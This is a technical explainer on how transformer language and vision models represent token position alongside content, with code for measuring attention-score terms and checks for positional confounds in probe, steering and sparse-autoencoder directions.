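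Individual heads specialise in rebuilding position. In one model, keeping head 6 unrotated during recovery lowered row accuracy by 5.2 points and column accuracy by only 0.1. Removing the rotations from the most important rebuilding head lowered image classification accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points when the early rotations had also been off, but by only 0.4 to 1.2 points in otherwise intact models. Rebuilding may therefore matter more after damage than in normal use. If language models rebuild position in the same way, removing a direction at a single layer will make it seem less important than it is.

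### Checks for a rotary model

An analyst can change the position indices, the mask and the first token separately. This code does so in Llama 3.2 1B and prints how much the average hidden states of tokens 400 to 599 change at each layer:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModel

model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B", attn_implementation="eager").float()

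n = 1000
ids = torch.randint(1000, 100000, (8, n))     # random strings
ids[:, 0] = model.config.bos_token_id
pos = torch.arange(n)[None]
off = torch.finfo(torch.float32).min
mask = torch.full((n, n), off).triu(1)

@torch.no_grad()
def states(ids, pos, mask):
    out = model(ids, position_ids=pos, attention_mask=mask[None, None],
                output_hidden_states=True)
    return torch.stack(out.hidden_states).mean(dim=1)[:, 400:600]

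moved = pos.clone();  moved[:, 400:600] -= 200
crop  = mask.clone(); crop[400:600, 1:400] = off
other = ids.clone();  other[:, 0] = 5000

base = states(ids, pos, mask)
for args in [(ids, pos + 1000, mask), (ids, moved, mask),
             (ids, pos, crop), (other, pos, mask)]:
    change = (states(*args) - base).norm(dim=-1).mean(dim=-1)
    print(change / base.norm(dim=-1).mean(dim=-1))
```

Adding 1,000 to every position index should change nothing beyond rounding error. If the change is larger, the model has another source of absolute position, or its rotation settings depend on the length of the text.

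Subtracting 200 from the indices of one block changes its distances to the rest of the text but not the number of tokens it can attend to. Cropping the mask keeps the indices but hides tokens 1 to 399 from the block. The first token stays visible, as in one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, because hiding it would disturb the many heads that attend to it. If position comes from the mask, the cropped block's average states should move towards those normal near the start of the text. Random strings are useful here because hiding their tokens removes no meaningful context. Cropping is also a milder change than removing the mask, which lets tokens attend to later ones for the first time.

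Replacing the first token changes content as well as position, so a large difference in the last line of output does not by itself show a positional effect. A better test is to try several replacements and check whether the average states at, for example, positions 50 and 500 become harder to tell apart. For a regression on attention, it also helps to exclude pairs that include the first token and to confirm that first-layer scores stay the same when only the mask changes.

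## Judging how far position and content share the same coordinates

Position and content use nearly all the same coordinates in most transformers. Sharing coordinates does not by itself cause interference, because a dot product can still recover each signal exactly if their directions are orthogonal. Interference occurs only when a change in one signal alters what the network computes from the other.

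A linear readout can separate two signals whose directions partly overlap, but the overlap makes it more sensitive to noise. If the directions meet at an angle α, the shortest readout that measures content and ignores position has length 1/sin α. This length is 1 at 90 degrees and 2 at 30 degrees, so the readout picks up twice as much noise at 30 degrees. The highest average cosine that Song and Zhong measured between position components and text means was 0.32, which would lengthen the readout by less than 6% for a single pair of directions.

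Position and content can affect each other in a transformer even if they are orthogonal in the hidden state, because the transformer does more than take linear readouts. Attention multiplies two hidden states together, layer normalisation divides each one by its length, and rotary encoding rotates pairs of query and key coordinates.

### The four terms of an attention score

Suppose a hidden state is the sum of a content part *c* and a position part *p*, and let *W* combine a head's query and key matrices. The score between a query at position *i* and a key at position *j* is then

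$$(c_i+p_i)^\top W(c_j+p_j) = c_i^\top W c_j + c_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W c_j + p_i^\top W p_j$$

The first term compares the content of the two tokens, and the last compares their positions. The two cross terms compare the content of either token with the position of the other, so they can link particular words to particular positions.

The cross terms can be nonzero even when *c* and *p* are orthogonal. For example, *p* = (1, 1) and *c* = (1, −1) have a dot product of zero. If *W* is the identity matrix, the cross term is also zero, but if *W* triples the second coordinate and leaves the first unchanged, the cross term is 1 − 3 = −2. The cross terms vanish for every pair of tokens if the content and position subspaces are orthogonal and *W* maps each one into itself.

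A cross term can also be large and have no effect, because softmax cancels anything that is the same for all of a query's keys. An analyst should therefore measure how much the term varies across keys rather than how large it is.

Position can override content even when the attention score has no cross terms between the two. Suppose a matching word far back in the text scores 3 higher than the neighbouring token on content but 5 lower on position. Its total score is 2 lower, so it gets about 0.14 times the neighbour's attention weight.

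Real hidden states also have an overall mean, which turns four terms into nine. The three with the mean on the key side are constant across keys, so softmax cancels them. Six remain, much as in the expansion that Kamoda and colleagues used for GPT-2's first layer. This code measures them for one head of GPT-2 small:

```python
import numpy as np
from transformers import GPT2Model

model = GPT2Model.from_pretrained("gpt2").eval().requires_grad_(False)
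layer, head = 6, 0
block = model.h[layer]

# ids: token numbers, texts x positions, all texts equally long
h = model(ids, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states[layer]
X = block.ln_1(h).numpy()[:, 1:]              # drop the first token

W = block.attn.c_attn.weight.numpy()
b = block.attn.c_attn.bias.numpy()
s = 64 * head
Wq, bq = W[:, s:s+64], b[s:s+64]
Wk = W[:, 768+s:768+s+64]

mu  = X.mean(axis=(0, 1))
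pos = X.mean(axis=0) - mu
con = X[0] - mu - pos                         # content of the first text
T = len(pos)

queries = {"mean": np.tile(mu @ Wq + bq, (T, 1)),
           "position": pos @ Wq, "content": con @ Wq}
keys = {"position": pos @ Wk, "content": con @ Wk}

for qname, q in queries.items():
    for kname, k in keys.items():
        S = q @ k.T / 8
        print(qname, kname,
              np.mean([S[i, :i+1].var() for i in range(1, T)]))
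```

Each printed number is the variance of one term across the tokens that a query can attend to. The six numbers may not add up to the variance of the whole score, because the terms can be correlated. In a rotary model, the code would have to rotate every part before taking the dot product. The key-side mean would then no longer cancel, because rotation would make it vary with position.

### Which terms drive GPT-2's heads

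Song and Zhong applied the four-term split to GPT-2 heads involved in continuing repeated sequences. The position–position term accounts for the attention pattern of a head that attends to neighbouring tokens. The content–content term accounts for the patterns of a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token and a head that attends to the token just after an earlier copy, so the latter head does not rely on a fixed distance.

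The content component can include information that an earlier head copied from the previous token, so a match between content components may depend on word order.

Song and Zhong also looked for the same division in the weights. For the 12 heads of layer 6, they set aside the diagonal of *W*, expressed the rest in the principal directions of the position component, and deleted small entries. In many heads, the remaining entries clustered in about the first 20 directions. They describe *W* as roughly a small positional block plus a diagonal part that strengthens or weakens token matches.

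The cross terms would vanish if all the diagonal entries were equal and position and content were exactly orthogonal. Song and Zhong present this as an ideal case. The entries of a trained diagonal vary, and the example with multipliers of 1 and 3 shows how this variation brings the cross terms back, so they have to be measured in each head.

In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position–position term is highest at the current token for over 80% of positions. The position components change smoothly along the text, so nearby tokens also score highly. Song and Zhong suggest this is why so many heads attend locally.

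They also prove that a single matrix can handle the four interactions almost independently. If *W* is a sum of a few products of position and content directions, the error from treating the interactions separately is proportional to the greatest overlap between the two sets of directions. A head can therefore treat position and content differently even though they are added together.

### Two encoders that separate the terms

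Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, object to this sharing because they think position and meaning are too different to pass through the same query and key matrices. They also argue that a word has little connection with its absolute position. When they plotted the four terms in a trained BERT model for a batch of sentences, both cross terms between word and position looked uniform.

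A perfectly uniform cross term would be harmless. Also, if the plots average over the batch, one word's preference for a certain position would be lost among the other words.

Their design, TUPE, keeps position vectors out of the word embeddings. It drops both cross terms and gives position its own matrices, $U^Q$ and $U^K$:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}\,(x_iW^Q)(x_jW^K)^\top + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}\,(p_iU^Q)(p_jU^K)^\top$$

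Here *x* is the hidden state, written as a row vector. All layers share the position term, so the model computes it once. The CLS token summarises the input, and a summary should not favour the first few words, so TUPE also replaces position scores that involve CLS with learned constants.

On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, TUPE raised the average score from 82.96 to 84.47. When both models had a bias for relative distance, the average rose from 83.66 to 85.04. More than half of the first gain came from one of the nine scores, for grammatical acceptability, which rose from 55.19 to 63.09. These gains combine the effects of the separate matrices, the missing cross terms and the special treatment of CLS.

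He, Liu and colleagues (2020) made nearly the opposite choice in *DeBERTa*. DeBERTa has a content vector for each token and a position vector for each relative distance. It drops the position–position term and keeps both cross terms, because the link between two words depends on both the words and the distance between them. For example, "deep" and "learning" are much more closely connected when they are adjacent.

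The designs of TUPE and DeBERTa are compatible, as Ke and colleagues note. TUPE removes interactions between words and absolute positions, while DeBERTa keeps interactions between words and relative distances.

DeBERTa still needs absolute position for some predictions. In "a new store opened beside the new mall", both nouns follow "new", so their immediate surroundings don't show which is the subject. The model introduces absolute position only after its last transformer layer, just before it predicts the missing words. He et al. report that this worked much better than adding it at the input, and suggest that early absolute position may stop a model from learning enough about relative position.

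The large DeBERTa model scored 91.1% on a test of logical inference between sentences, compared with 90.2% for a RoBERTa model trained on about twice as much data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes DeBERTa models as still widely used, for example as the basis of reward models, which score other models' outputs.

In both designs, position reaches the hidden states even though the terms of the score are separate. It affects the attention weights, which determine what each hidden state receives. An analyst therefore still has to measure the position component of these models layer by layer.

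### Competition through normalisation

Normalisation fixes a vector's total length, so a longer position part leaves a shorter content part, even when the two are orthogonal. Suppose the content part of a hidden state has length 3 and the position part, at right angles to it, has length 4. The whole vector has length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Scaling it to length 1 gives the content part length 3/5 = 0.6 and the position part length 4/5 = 0.8. Without the position part, the content part would have length 1 after scaling.

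The effect is larger in attention scores, which multiply two normalised states. If both tokens have these proportions, their content–content term is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of what it would be without position. The content is still present, and larger weights later in the model can offset a constant reduction.

A reduction that varies along the text is hard to make up for. If the position part has length 4 at one token and length 1 at another, the same content comes out at 0.60 at the first token and 0.95 at the second. A readout of a purely semantic direction would then change with position, even though position has no component along it. In GPT-2, the position vectors have fairly even lengths except near the start of a text, which limits this effect at the input.

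Content shrinks position in the same way. If an unusual word has a content part of length 12, a position part of length 4 shrinks to 0.32, so a position readout can depend on the word.

To check whether position and content compete for length, an analyst can plot the average length of the content part against position, before and after normalisation. A slope that appears only after normalisation comes from this competition. Layer normalisation in real models also subtracts the average of the coordinates and applies learned gains, so the check should use the model's own normalisation step.

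### An encoder with reserved coordinates

In May 2026, Lequeu and colleagues went further than TUPE or DeBERTa by separating the hidden states themselves. Their encoder reserves 48 coordinates of each hidden state for position and 720 for semantics. It normalises the two parts separately, so growth in one does not shrink the other, and gives each part its own queries, keys and values. Each attention head adds the scores from both parts to a learned bias for relative distance, then applies the same attention weights to both sets of values.

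The positional and semantic vectors mix directly only in the feed-forward step, which takes both as input but updates each separately. The model learns by predicting missing words from the 720 semantic coordinates alone.

They trained it on about 22 billion tokens, alongside three ordinary encoders with 720 coordinates. One adds learned absolute position vectors to the embeddings, one uses a learned relative bias, and one uses rotary encoding. All four have six layers with six heads each and accept up to 512 tokens. The separated model has about 6% more parameters than the others.

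#### What the position coordinates came to hold

In the separated model, two principal components account for 94.1% of the variance of the learned position vectors. These components are slow waves, with over 98% of their strength in the four lowest frequencies. In the model that adds position vectors to the embeddings, the first two components account for only 23.4% of the variance and are mostly fast waves.

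Separation may not be the only cause of this difference. The separated model has a relative bias for nearby tokens, while the mixed model has to make fine distinctions using its position vectors. A table with 720 columns can also spread variance over more directions than one with 48. A mixed model with the same relative bias would be a closer comparison.

In later layers, the position coordinates began to reflect the document's structure, with tokens from the same sentence forming increasingly distinct clusters. This did not happen when Lequeu and colleagues split the feed-forward step in two so that position and content could no longer mix there. The position part evidently needs information about content, such as where a sentence ends, to represent more than a token count.

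They also removed each source of information from the attention scores, one at a time. Nine of the 36 heads specialised in matching content. Absolute position strongly affected the rest, and no head depended mainly on relative distance.

#### Where a probe finds position

Linear probes tried to predict each token's position from the hidden states. The scores are R², the share of variance that the probe explains on new documents:

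| Hidden states | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary model | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Relative-bias model | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Mixed absolute model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Separated, position part | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 | – |
| Separated, semantic part | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

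Position and content are only partly separated. The semantic part explains 44% of the variance in position at layer 0 and 18% at the end. Positional information can enter the semantic part through the shared attention weights and the feed-forward step.

The semantic part holds almost all the information about position within a sentence, with scores of 0.73 to 0.76 in layers 1 to 4, compared with about 0.06 for the position part. The reserved coordinates therefore hold position in the document but little information about position within a sentence.

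A third probe predicted which sentence of the document a token was in, and its scores closely followed those for token position. This match adds little evidence about structure, because later tokens are in later sentences. The probe scored 0.94 on the position part at layer 0, before the sentence clusters had developed.

#### Why the final layer loses position

In the mixed absolute model, the probe's score falls from 0.82 to 0.24 in the final layer, though the paper's text gives 0.34, which is still a steep fall. Lequeu and colleagues suspected that the training objective caused the drop, since the final layer has to prepare a prediction of the missing word.

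They tested this by retraining the separated model with one change, predicting words from all 768 coordinates. Up to layer 4, the retrained model's position scores were similar to the original's. In the last layer, the position part lost much of its information only in the retrained model.

This is good evidence that the objective causes at least part of the loss of position information, because the architecture and training data were the same. It does not show that position information interfered with predicting words, since training might also discard information that is merely unnecessary. In the original separated model, position information survives in the last layer's position part because that part has no effect on the prediction, so training never adjusts it.

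#### What separation gained

The separated model did about as well as the others on general tests. It averaged 0.78 on GLUE, compared with 0.79 for both the rotary and mixed absolute models, and it matched the rotary model at finding answers in a passage.

The gains appeared on Flash-Holmes, a benchmark that probes hidden states for 65 linguistic phenomena. Lequeu and colleagues also trained a rotary model with 768 coordinates to allow for the difference in size:

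| Field | Rotary, 720 | Rotary, 768 | Separated, 720 + 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Reasoning | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Semantics | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Discourse | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Syntax | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The separated model scored best on 42 phenomena, including 12 ties. Most differences were small, but it scored 0.89 on judging sentence order, compared with 0.63 for the larger rotary model.

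The probes read all 768 coordinates, so they could use the position part directly, which might well help with a task such as sentence order. These results therefore don't show that the semantic coordinates became better at representing meaning. Probing the 720 semantic coordinates alone would show whether they did. The absolute and relative baselines have identical results for all 65 phenomena, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models and suggests a reporting error, so the comparison with the rotary models is more reliable.

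### How content shifts a rotary pair's preferred distance

In rotary models, content and position also share each pair of query and key coordinates, because content sets the angle from which the pair starts to turn. If the query part starts at angle $\phi_q$ and the key part at $\phi_k$, the pair's contribution peaks at the distance $r = (\phi_k-\phi_q)/\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle the pair turns per token. For example, if $\theta$ is 0.1 radians and the query starts at angle 0, the contribution peaks 3 tokens back for a word whose key starts at 0.3 radians, and 8 tokens back for a word whose key starts at 0.8 radians.

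In a pair that turns 0.001 radians per token, the same difference would move the peak by 500 tokens, but the peak is also 100 times as wide, so the shift is no larger relative to the peak's width. At any given distance, the two words' angles differ by 0.5 radians however fast the pair turns.

A trained head can avoid the problem by giving every word the same starting angle, as the positional heads in Gemma nearly do. Content could then affect only the key's length in that pair. To measure how closely a head does this, an analyst can average the unit vectors $(\cos\phi_k, \sin\phi_k)$ over many tokens, using keys from before the rotation. An average with length near 1 means the words share an angle, while a length near 0 means their angles are spread out and the preferred distance depends heavily on the word.

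### Polar encoding

Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, remove content's influence on the angle. In their method, PoPE, each single coordinate *x* of a query or key becomes a strength $\mu = \ln(1+e^x)$, a function called softplus that is always positive. Position alone determines the angle. The score is

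$$\sum_{c=1}^{d}\mu_{q,c}\,\mu_{k,c}\cos(\theta_c r-\delta_c)$$

where $\delta_c$ is a learned offset that is the same for every word. Content can make a contribution stronger or weaker but cannot move its peak. Each coordinate has its own speed, so a head has *d* speeds instead of *d*/2.

They devised a task called Indirect Indexing to test this. The model reads a string of 20 to 40 different letters, then a letter from the string and a shift, such as *z* and −3, and has to name the letter three places to the left of *z*. They trained small models on a million examples, with three random seeds each:

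| Encoding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Polar (PoPE) | 94.8% |
| Rotary, half of the coordinates | 28.5% |
| ALiBi, half of the heads | 27.4% |
| Rotary, all coordinates | 11.2% |
| Learned absolute | 10.1% |
| Sinusoidal | 1.9% |

PoPE clearly learns this task far more easily under these conditions. The cause is less certain, because the failure is not specific to rotary encoding. Like PoPE, ALiBi does not let content set an angle, yet it also did badly when half of the heads used it. PoPE also has twice as many rotation speeds, which could account for some of its advantage.

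The gains on ordinary text are much smaller. The table gives perplexity on web text for models of three sizes, along with versions of PoPE that lack one of its parts:

| Encoding | 124 million | 253 million | 774 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 21.55 | 18.88 | 15.85 |
| PoPE | 21.33 | 18.55 | 15.45 |
| PoPE without the learned offset | 21.42 | 18.57 | – |
| PoPE with ReLU instead of softplus | 21.55 | 18.90 | – |
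| PoPE without softplus | 21.57 | 18.93 | – |

PoPE's improvement over rotary encoding grew from 1.0% to 2.5% with model size. Average accuracy on six other language tests rose by 0.9, 0.02 and 0.7 percentage points. PoPE also predicted music and human DNA sequences slightly better.

The results from the reduced versions only partly fit the explanation. Without softplus, strengths can be negative, which is equivalent to turning the angle by half a circle. Content can then affect the angle again, and the gain disappears, which fits the explanation. But ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, also stops content from changing the angle, and it brings no gain either. Stopping content from changing the angle is therefore not enough to improve perplexity, although ReLU may have drawbacks that cancel a real benefit.

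PoPE's advantage is clearer on long texts. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues took models trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested them on book text of up to 10,240 tokens. The rotary models deteriorated badly, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones. The PoPE models remained largely stable without further training. Beyond 4,096 tokens, they also outperformed rotary models that had been fine-tuned at that length with YaRN, a method for extending rotary models to longer texts.

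The trained PoPE models have large strengths in the fastest coordinates in every layer but the first, whereas the rotary models' strengths are concentrated at a few speeds. This suggests that rotary encoding partly causes the division described earlier, in which content matching happens mainly in slow pairs. However, softplus turns an entry of 0 into a strength of 0.69, so a coordinate that would look idle in a rotary model can look active in PoPE.

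PoPE also requires more computation. For the largest model, the extra arithmetic is about 6% of a layer's total at 1,024 tokens and 17% at 4,096. The current implementation also doubles the memory needed for queries and keys, though a different one could avoid this.

### Separation or mixing

A model that mixes position and content in the same coordinates can vary how much space position takes up from layer to layer. In GPT-2, for example, positional information fades over the last few layers. A fixed partition keeps that space constant. Lequeu and colleagues reserve 48 coordinates for position in every layer, though two directions hold about 90% of the variance in those coordinates.

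Mixing position and content also takes up few directions, and in GPT-2 these are nearly orthogonal to the text means, although nobody designed them to be. Competition between position and content for vector length is probably a bigger problem than the loss of those directions, and normalising the two separately would remove that competition.

Some interaction between position and content is also useful. DeBERTa keeps its cross terms because how much the distance between two words matters depends on which words they are. The separated encoder could not represent sentence structure until its feed-forward step mixed position and content.

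Keeping position and content in separate coordinates is most useful when a later task needs position. Training on word prediction removes much of the positional information from the final layer of an encoder that mixes the two, so tasks that use that layer's output, such as judging sentence order, may suffer. With separate coordinates, an analyst also knows where to look for position, but still has to check the semantic coordinates for it.

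Separating position from content does not solve every problem attributed to mixing them. In *Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention*, Pynadath and Zhang (2026) studied models that generate text in random order, which need the next token's position without access to its content. They rotated each query by the position of the token to predict and each key by the position of its own token. This worked about as well as masked diffusion, which generates text by filling in blanks, on sequences of 128 characters, but clearly worse on sequences of 1,024.

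Pynadath and Zhang suggest that each hidden state has to both predict the next token and summarise the text so far, and that these tasks require attention to different tokens. Their models had only 8 million parameters, and they did not test the two-stream design that they believe avoids the conflict.

The case for separating position from content is stronger inside rotary pairs than in hidden states. A hidden state has hundreds of dimensions, so training can keep position and content nearly orthogonal even when they share every coordinate. Rotation changes both coordinates of a rotary pair, which leaves no direction where content is unaffected by position. PoPE's results on long texts suggest that this restriction hurts performance, at least in models of up to 774 million parameters.

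## Testing whether a semantic direction is partly positional

Because position and content share coordinates, an analyst looking for one can easily pick up some of the other. A common way to find a direction for a concept is to average the hidden states of texts that have the concept, then subtract the average for texts that lack it. The result reflects every average difference between the two groups, including any average difference in token position.

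### How position gets into a concept direction

Suppose an analyst wants a direction for apologies in emails. Along the first coordinate, hidden states average 3 in apologies and 0 in other sentences. Along the second, each token of position adds 0.1. Apologies tend to follow a greeting, so they stand at token 40 on average, while the other sentences in the sample average token 12. The difference of means is

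$$(3,\ 0.1\times 40) - (0,\ 0.1\times 12) = (3,\ 2.8)$$

The estimated direction has a cosine of 0.73 with the true direction, (1, 0), and position accounts for 47% of its squared length. Comparing apologies with other sentences at the same positions would give (3, 0), which has the same direction as (1, 0).

Accuracy on held-out sentences from the same sample would not reveal the mistake. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the apologies are spread evenly over tokens 20 to 60, and the other sentences are spread evenly over tokens 1 to 23. The mistaken direction then classifies about 98% of held-out sentences correctly, compared with 93% for the true direction. If both kinds of sentence are instead spread evenly over tokens 1 to 60, the mistaken direction's accuracy drops to 76%, while the true direction's stays at 93%.

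When no matched counterexamples exist, a common shortcut is to subtract the average of the whole dataset, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. This cancels any offset that all the texts share, but it does not remove the positional component. If apologies make up a share *s* of the dataset, the result is 1 − *s* times the original difference, so it still points along (3, 2.8).

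The result also depends on which tokens are used. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) estimates and scores the probe at the last token of each text in its main experiments. The last token's position equals the length of the text, so any difference in length between the classes becomes a difference in position. Averaging over all tokens, another variant in the paper, only halves this difference. For texts of 40 and 12 tokens, the average positions are 20.5 and 6.5, and the cosine in the example rises to 0.91. Scoring every token and keeping the maximum introduces another bias, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score.

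Changing the estimation method won't necessarily remove a positional confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a similar confound with answer labels instead of position. The models mostly failed on one class of logical inference question, so a vector meant to separate successes from failures mainly captured a preference for one label. The first principal component had the same fault as the difference of means, and steering with it lowered accuracy on the other class to 44.2%. The fault came from the choice of examples, which is also what needs to change when the confound is position.

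### Variance explained by position

The cheapest test needs only the direction and a set of ordinary texts. Let *z* be the dot product of a hidden state with the direction, and $\bar z_t$ its average at position *t*. The share of variance that position explains is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\bar z_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

This measure uses a separate average for every position, so it detects a pattern of any shape. With *N* texts of equal length, the share expected by chance is about 1/*N*, or 0.5% for 200 texts.

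A direction can have a high share without having a positional part. In the email sample, position explains 87% of the variance along the mistaken direction and 61% along the true one, because position largely predicts which sentences are apologies. When both kinds of sentence are spread evenly over tokens 1 to 60, the shares fall to 45% and 0%. A low share is more informative because it means position hardly shifts the average reading in those texts, though effects that run in opposite directions in different texts can still cancel out in the average.

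### Moving the same text

Adding neutral filler before a passage changes its position while keeping its words. The analyst measures the projection onto the direction at the same tokens with, for example, 0, 50 and 200 tokens of filler in front. Any special start token stays first. In a rotary model, the filler has to consist of real tokens because shifting every position index by the same amount has no effect.

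In the email example, 28 tokens of filler raise the reading along the mistaken direction by 1.91, almost as much as the 2.19 difference between an apology and another sentence at the same position. The filler doesn't change the reading along the true direction.

Plotting the readings separately for sentences with and without the concept helps show whether a direction is partly positional. If both readings rise by the same amount, the direction probably has a positional part. If they move closer together, the cause may be normalisation, which shrinks one component of an embedding when others grow. This affects purely semantic directions too.

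Filler also changes the context, so position may not explain every change. For example, an apology may read differently after a recipe than at the start of an email. Comparing several fillers of the same length shows how much their wording matters. In a model with a learned position table, such as GPT-2, the analyst can also shift the position indices without adding any text.

### Matching positions

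The next step is to estimate the direction again from examples that differ in the concept but not in position. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) pairs examples that share a prompt but have different answer tokens, one positive and one negative, and takes the hidden state from the answer token. Both states in a pair therefore have the same position, and the average effect of position cancels in the difference between them.

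Randomising positions can also keep a probe from relying on position. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) gives a model a list of 20 sentences, each placing an object in a lettered box, and applies linear probes to the hidden state at the box letter. One probe predicts the sentence's place in the list (chance is 5%). A control probe predicts which of 82 objects is in the box (chance is about 1.2%). The objects change places at random between prompts, so an object's place doesn't help predict which object it is. The first probe's results need more careful interpretation because the sentences are similar in length, which makes place in the list almost equivalent to token position.

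With an existing dataset, the analyst can compare the classes at each position where both occur:

```python
import numpy as np

def share(z, t):
    """Share of the variance of z that position t explains."""
    fitted = np.zeros(len(z))
    for p in np.unique(t):
        fitted[t == p] = z[t == p].mean()
    return fitted.var() / z.var()

def matched_direction(H, t, y):
    """Difference of means at equal positions (y is 1 or 0)."""
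    gaps, weights = [], []
    for p in np.unique(t):
        a, b = H[(t == p) & (y == 1)], H[(t == p) & (y == 0)]
        if len(a) and len(b):
            gaps.append(a.mean(axis=0) - b.mean(axis=0))
            weights.append(len(a) * len(b) / (len(a) + len(b)))
    return np.average(gaps, axis=0, weights=weights)
```

In the email sample, only token positions 20 to 23 contain both apologies and other sentences. The matched estimate would use about 10% of the apologies and 17% of the other sentences, so it would be right on average but noisy. Collecting apologies from the openings of emails would be better.

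A low cosine between the matched and unmatched directions suggests a confound only if it is clearly lower than the cosine between two matched estimates from separate halves of the data. Matching on token position can still leave differences in sentence length, position within the paragraph, or number of line breaks. The matched direction may also overlap the position subspace without any confound, because a model need not store a concept in a direction orthogonal to position.

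### What position alone can predict

A classifier trained only on token position, without the hidden state, measures how badly position confounds a dataset. It should have a separate category for each position or range of positions, because a linear rule would miss a concept that is common only in the middle of a text. For a probe applied to the last token, the classifier can use text length instead.

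A classifier that uses only position is right about 95% of the time on the email sample. Against that baseline, the mistaken direction's 98% accuracy is much less impressive, and the true direction's 93% would look like a failure. On the evenly spread sentences, the position-only classifier scores 50%.

This result describes the dataset rather than the model, so a high score shows only that a probe could have succeeded by reading position. A score at chance rules out position as a shortcut in that dataset, though the direction could still respond to position in other texts.

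### Intervening on the direction

To test what the direction does in the model, an analyst can estimate the position component from unrelated texts, take its leading principal components, and split the concept direction into the parts inside and outside the subspace they span. The analyst can then add each part separately to the hidden states to see which one produces the expected behaviour. If the outside part works as well as the whole direction, the positional part is unnecessary for that behaviour.

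To test whether positional features matter because of the positions they encode, Mannes and colleagues exchanged the features' values between patches in vision transformers with learned position vectors. Accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points when each patch received values from the same place in another image, and by 24 to 31 points more when the values came from other places in the same image. The same test would suit a language feature suspected of being partly positional. Exchanging its values between different texts at the same position should have little effect if the feature is positional and a large one if it is semantic. Exchanging them between positions with similar content should show the opposite pattern.

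If removing a direction has little or no effect, that is only weak evidence that the direction isn't positional, because other directions may hold the same information. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, removing the direction that best predicted position reduced the positional signal in attention by only 3%. A large effect should be compared with a control, such as an equally large edit in a random direction.

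### Concepts that are defined by position

Some concepts, such as "start of a document", are positional by definition, although recognising the start of a document also takes content like a title or a greeting. Matching positions would compare the first token of one text with the first token of another, which would remove what the analyst wants to find.

Joining two documents in one prompt can show whether a direction represents the start of a document or the start of the context. If it represents the start of a document, it should respond again where the second document begins, perhaps at token 500. Otherwise, it should respond only at the beginning of the prompt.

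Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on Gemma 2 2B, a rotary model, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They found directions that track the distance from the last paragraph break, then added line breaks that changed only the formatting. The directions did not respond to the added breaks, which suggests that they track real changes of paragraph. They are therefore partly positional and partly semantic, because they measure distance from a point that depends on meaning.

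### Positional features in sparse autoencoders

Analysts can also look for mixing with sparse autoencoders, which produce thousands of directions, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one to test. Each direction could respond to position, content or both.

GPT-2 small's input is the easiest case because it is exactly the sum of a token vector and a position vector. One autoencoder for this layer, trained on texts of 128 tokens, has 24,576 features. Only about 50 are positional, and these barely overlap with the semantic features. Researchers identified them by averaging each feature's activation over the whole vocabulary at each position, then taking the highest of these averages.

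Together, these features cover the text, with one or more features for each of the first few positions and later features that each cover a range of positions. This is consistent with GPT-2's position table, where early rows are farther apart than later ones. Before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero, each feature's response is close to a sine wave over position, but only one peak rises above zero.

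Beyond token 128, positional and semantic features are no longer cleanly separated. The positional features respond as if late tokens were near the beginning, and some semantic features activate on the wrong words. For example, a feature for arrows such as "->" also activates on the token "leep" late in a text. An analyst who tested this feature only on short texts would call it purely semantic.

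Attention mixes position and content in later layers, so the split at the input may not last. One way to check is to calculate the share of each feature's variance that position explains. If nearly all the features scored close to 0% or 100%, the autoencoder would have separated position and content well. A feature with a score in between could mix the two, but it could also respond to words that are more common at some positions, so it would need the filler and matching tests.

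*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* tracks the average activation of all features across GPT-2 small's 1,024 positions. The average rises and falls about twice over the text in most layers and about four times in layers 1 to 3. Setting the position vectors to zero or shuffling them removes this pattern, which is good evidence that the position vectors cause it. However, an average over all features doesn't show how many of them are positional.

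Queries and keys can be much more positional than hidden states. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* trained autoencoders with 256 features on a previous-token head in a small, two-layer, attention-only model. Almost every feature corresponded to one position, and together they covered more than 120 of the 128 positions. For most query features, the 2,000 strongest activations across 500,000 tokens all came from a single position. The query feature for position 40 had a large dot product with the key feature for position 39, as a previous-token head requires.

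About ten features were not positional. One key feature responded to word fragments that usually come before a vowel, such as "qu" and "scr". In a previous-token head of GPT-2 small, each feature was spread over 10 to 20 positions, and neither larger autoencoders nor longer training narrowed the spread. The features still reproduced the attention pattern well, which makes sense if this head does not need one feature per position.

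Sun and colleagues studied features active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Across 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each, they measured the rank correlation between each feature's direction and the distance from the start of the text, the last line break or the last full stop. They counted a feature as positional if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Features that track position within a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text appeared throughout the model.

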